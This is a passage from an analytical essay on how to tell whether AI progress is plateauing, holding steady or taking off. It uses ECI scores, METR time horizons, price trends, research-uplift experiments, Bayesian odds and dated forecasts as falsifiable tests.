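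None of these estimates shows that progress kept getting faster after 2024, and a straight line is the simplest description of the two years to September 2026. The index rose from about 142 for o1 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The last rise, of 17 points, took just under 13 months, a rate of 16 points a year.

The November scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches about 168.2 on 17 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.7 to 174.3. The highest score, 173.4, is near the top of that interval and about four and a half months ahead of the line, but the next-best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 169.8, less than two points above the line. So the case for a new acceleration in public models depends on two releases. It will be much stronger if the next few records are also four or five points above the line.

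### Is a straight line steady progress?

Each extra point on the ECI multiplies the odds of success on a typical benchmark by about the same factor, and roughly every 5 points doubles the length of tasks that models can complete. A straight line on the ECI therefore means exponential growth in task length.

That conversion still works reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5, which corresponds to 3.4 doublings and would raise GPT-5's horizon from about three and a half hours to 38. On its newest suite, METR measured about 40 hours for recent models including GPT-6 Astra. The agreement may be partly luck, since METR measured the two models on different suites. The same conversion gives about 90 hours for a model with an ECI of 173.4. A METR measurement well below that would suggest that a point on the index represents less task length than before.

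Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year's gain takes about ten times as much effective compute as the last, so the same line shows diminishing returns when measured against its inputs.

The link with useful work is even weaker. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as high.

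Part of this gap is definitional, since an expert on the project might need only a tenth of the time that METR assigns to a task. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to only five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the current pace. It becomes a serious problem for the straight line if it keeps widening, as Naam argues it did from June to October.

OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours suggests the opposite. It doubled between March and October, a rise of 1.05 in log-odds. If success falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's typical results, the 50% horizon on this work doubled roughly every four months, the same pace as on benchmarks. The two results may differ because reliability at 80% improved more slowly than the success rate on long tasks, or because they compare different months. Researchers also change what they ask of AI as it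 improves. The success rate understates progress if they hand over harder work, and overstates it if they learn to avoid requests that are likely to fail.

### Progress per unit of compute

If AI progress slowed, ECI points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute would help show whether companies were adding less compute or current methods were yielding smaller gains.

Epoch AI combines ability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in leading models came from more compute and how much from better software. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year. Outsiders cannot tell whether a new record came from a better method or more compute, because companies keep the compute behind recent models secret.

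METR, which had inside information, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, raising the annual gain from 16 points to about 30 while compute still grows fourfold a year would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 28-fold a year instead of threefold. That would be an extraordinary change, which is a reason to look for other explanations.

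One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, which Naam thinks accounts for much of the acceleration visible in public data. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because staff and experimental compute are inputs too. METR considered such explanations and, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not kept it going for so long.

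Outsiders can't check that judgment because of the redactions, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A yearly figure for the compute needed to reach a fixed internal score would be far more useful. A company could publish it as a ratio without revealing the size of its training runs.

### The price of a fixed capability

Prices are public, so they are a convenient but imperfect substitute for efficiency data. The relevant price is the cost of reaching a fixed score, because the price of the best available model also changes with its quality. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. Gundlach and others estimate 5- to 10-fold, and Emberson and Roodman estimate 13-fold on average across reasoning, mathematics and science tests.

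These price falls are steeper than technical improvement alone would produce. Genewein and colleagues put the combined effect of better hardware and more efficient models at a little over fourfold a year, and attribute the rest to competition and better ways of serving models to customers. A price war could therefore be mistaken for faster technical progress.

Price per token (the unit of text by which developers pay) and price per task can change by very different amounts. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. But on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). To cost that little with the same mix of input and output, it would have to use less than 42% as many tokens as the old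 model. On OpenAI's internal test GDPval v2, it used only 22% fewer output tokens, which combined with the lower price would cut the output bill by about 38%.

The cost of a task can also rise while a given level of capability gets cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $7.09 per coding task, about 15% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 7 points higher. This does not show whether coding help at GPT-5.6 Sol's level also became more expensive.

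Comparing the costs of two companies' models at one point in time doesn't measure how fast prices fall. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. But OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and its own model at a lower one, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40% of the cost.

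Prices for ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC puzzle sets, come closer to what is needed. In February 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% at $0.17, as thezvi reports, which implies that the price fell about 4.5-fold a year. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.5%, half a point below Gemini, at $0.06, which implies a fall of about 18-fold a year. A single pair of prices is not enough, and a good series would fix the score and average over many tests.

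Even a good price series would be weak evidence about a plateau, because companies could go on making existing abilities cheaper for years after the best models stopped improving. Prices are more useful as a sign of takeoff, since AI research done by AI should speed up efficiency gains. If the yearly fall in prices went from tenfold to thirtyfold and then to a hundredfold, without a collapse in profit margins, that would be strong evidence of a takeoff.

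### Tasks that are hard to check

Progress could continue in coding and mathematics but level off on work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index, the ECI. This suggests that a high ECI score is not enough to show that a model can do a job. But a pass mark measures progress poorly, because a model that had improved from hopeless to nearly acceptable would still fail.

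Comparisons between successive models would be a better indicator, but the results so far are mixed. thezvi describes a large gain for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, but the model's score on a benchmark of legal work rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. The older and cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still led on two tests in which a judge rates finished work. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative despite its scores. thezvi quotes the media company Every as saying that nobody there who tried the model switched to it and that the team considered its writing a step backwards, though several people praised it for difficult mathematics.

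User reactions are weak evidence because users' standards rise with each release and they choose what to try. A stronger test would be to give an old and a new model the same assignments and have the same experts compare the results without knowing which model produced which. If new models won about half the time for a year while still improving at coding, that would be good evidence of a plateau limited to work that is hard to check. Such a plateau would make a takeoff in AI research harder to sustain, because the choice of research directions is also hard to check.

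### Experiments on research speed

METR has started to measure AI's effect on research in a way other organisations could repeat. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model additional training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

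Fable 5 scores 7.5 ECI points higher than Opus 4.6, so research on this task sped up by about 8% per point. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's staff survey, and about half of the roughly 15% that their model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. It is encouraging that two unrelated methods give similar answers, though both are weak. METR calls its experiment a pilot, and making a script run faster suits AI unusually well because the result can be checked by timing the script. The effect on research as a whole is probably smaller because it includes slower steps.

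Self-reports show a much faster change. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A randomized trial would show whether the benefit actually doubled.

Company risk classifications are less informative. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, thezvi reports. Models would eventually cross such a threshold under either a steady trend or a takeoff, so crossing it does not show how fast they were improving.

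### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule turns a measurement into odds on the three views. Suppose someone considers them equally likely and expects these rates for the ECI, with normally distributed errors:

- 6 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4, if a plateau has begun
- 15 ± 3 under a steady trend
- 25 ± 6 in a takeoff

The observed rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 16. Each view's likelihood is proportional to

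(1/s) · exp(−(16 − m)²/(2s²))

where m is the rate it predicts and s its standard deviation. This gives 0.011 for a plateau, 0.315 for a steady trend and 0.054 for a takeoff. Dividing each by their sum, 0.380, gives probabilities of about 3%, 83% and 14%.

The result is sensitive to the choice of window, as the next table shows. All three rows use the same predictions and priors.

| Period | Points a year | Plateau | Steady trend | Takeoff |
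|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 18.3 | 1% | 67% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) to GPT-6.2 Astra | 20.4 | 0.2% | 35% | 65% |

Including one more release more than doubles the probability of a takeoff. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro, which was a point below the trend, makes a takeoff the most likely outcome. The choice of starting date shouldn't change anyone's estimate this much, but the calculation is still useful for finding thresholds. With these predictions, a rate below about 11 favours a plateau over a steady trend, and one above about 19.5 favours a takeoff.

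The predictions are also debatable. If a takeoff implied 20 ± 6 points a year instead of 25 ± 6, its probability in the first row would rise from 14% to 29%. Combining several indicators can also easily lead to overconfidence. The ECI and time horizons measure the same models on similar work, so multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent would count much of the evidence twice.

None of these results can exclude a later plateau. For example, the steady trend could continue until 2040, or progress could stop in 2029. In both cases the expected rate in 2026 is 15 points a year. An observation of 16 is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds between them. The 3% in the first row is the probability that a plateau had already begun. Anyone who expects a plateau or a takeoff in 2029 has to argue from the limits on money, chips, data or methods.

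### Dated forecasts as tests

Forecasts with dates let other people check an argument about the future. The table lists several, with their results as of late November 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario: AI completes software tasks that take people months | about now | missed, at about 40 hours |
| METR's trend from 2019 to 2025: a horizon a little under 20 hours | end of 2026 | exceeded |
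| Epoch AI's trend line: an ECI of 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 | 1 January 2027 | 173.4 in November |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic: about a 30% chance that AI builds its successor without people | end of 2027 | open |
| OpenAI's target: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | open |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: median year for artificial general intelligence | 2050, if it arrives by 2100 | open |

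The AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI would by now be able to do much longer tasks than it can, as Naam points out. But METR's estimate of a doubled pace of research is several months ahead of the scenario, according to thezvi. In the scenario, long tasks and fast research arrive together. If AI can double the pace of research while managing tasks of only about a week, task length may be a poor guide to when a takeoff would begin. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

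The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, which is a clearer test than its earlier view. If 2027 ends without such a researcher and without a major pause, the result should count against the group's model of takeoff. The exception for pauses is reasonable, but the forecasters should say in advance how long a pause has to be to qualify.

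*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

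The panel's shorter-term predictions can be tested in 2027, unlike a forecast for 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This weakens the experts' case for slow progress on benchmarks. It is less relevant to the 2050 date, which also depends on occupations where benchmarks are poor guides.

A single missed forecast usually proves little. Clark puts the chance that AI will have built its own successor by the end of 2027 at 30%. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 5%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only about 1.4, because the two forecasts gave that result probabilities of 70% and 95%. If it does happen, the odds shift in Clark's favour by a factor of 6. People who expect a plateau should therefore publish their own forecasts of things that would happen only if they were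 right, such as a year in which the ECI record rises by less than 5 points.

### Thresholds and waiting times

Time horizons show how long it takes to tell gradual changes of pace apart. The next table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, and varies how long later doublings take.

| Each doubling takes | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
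| 10% longer than the last | 324 hours | about 1,600 hours |
| as long as the last | 403 hours | about 4,100 hours |
| 10% less time than the last | 576 hours | about 55,000 hours |

After one year, the takeoff is only 1.4 times as high as the steady trend, a difference that would be hard to detect because METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two. After two years it is more than 13 times as high, but tasks long enough to measure it would be hard to find, since 55,000 hours is about 27 years of full-time work.

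Thresholds for the ECI can be stricter because new records are frequent, recently about seven a year. At that rate, a line fitted to one year's records would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 points a year, or perhaps twice that with errors in the index itself. Rates of 10 and 20 points a year would therefore differ meaningfully from 15. The following tests would be fair to each view.

| View | What would count against it | Earliest date |
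|---|---|---|
| A plateau has begun | the ECI rises by more than 11 points a year and time horizons keep doubling within six months | late 2027 |
| The steady trend continues | a full year below 10 or above 20 ECI points, with a matching change in time horizons | late 2027 |
| A takeoff has begun | two successive years without a further rise in pace, while staff and compute grow as usual | late 2028 |

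The takeoff test needs a longer period because one fast year would also be consistent with a one-time jump. But a sudden takeoff could be clear much sooner. If the ECI rose 20 points in six months on tests that were still far from saturated, it would be foolish to wait until 2028 to draw a conclusion.

These rates should come from a line fitted to all the records, not from the gap between the first and the last. With the November 2026 scores, for example, the record would rise from 173.4 to about 182.4, only 9 points, if it returned to Epoch AI's trend line within a year. Comparing only the endpoints would classify that as a plateau, even though the two-year trend had not changed.

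Pauses also require an adjustment. If all the leading companies stopped improving their models for three months, a trend of 15 points a year would yield only about 11 points that year, right at the threshold. Analysts could subtract the pause from the elapsed time, but only if companies disclosed when it started, which work it covered and whether research continued during it.
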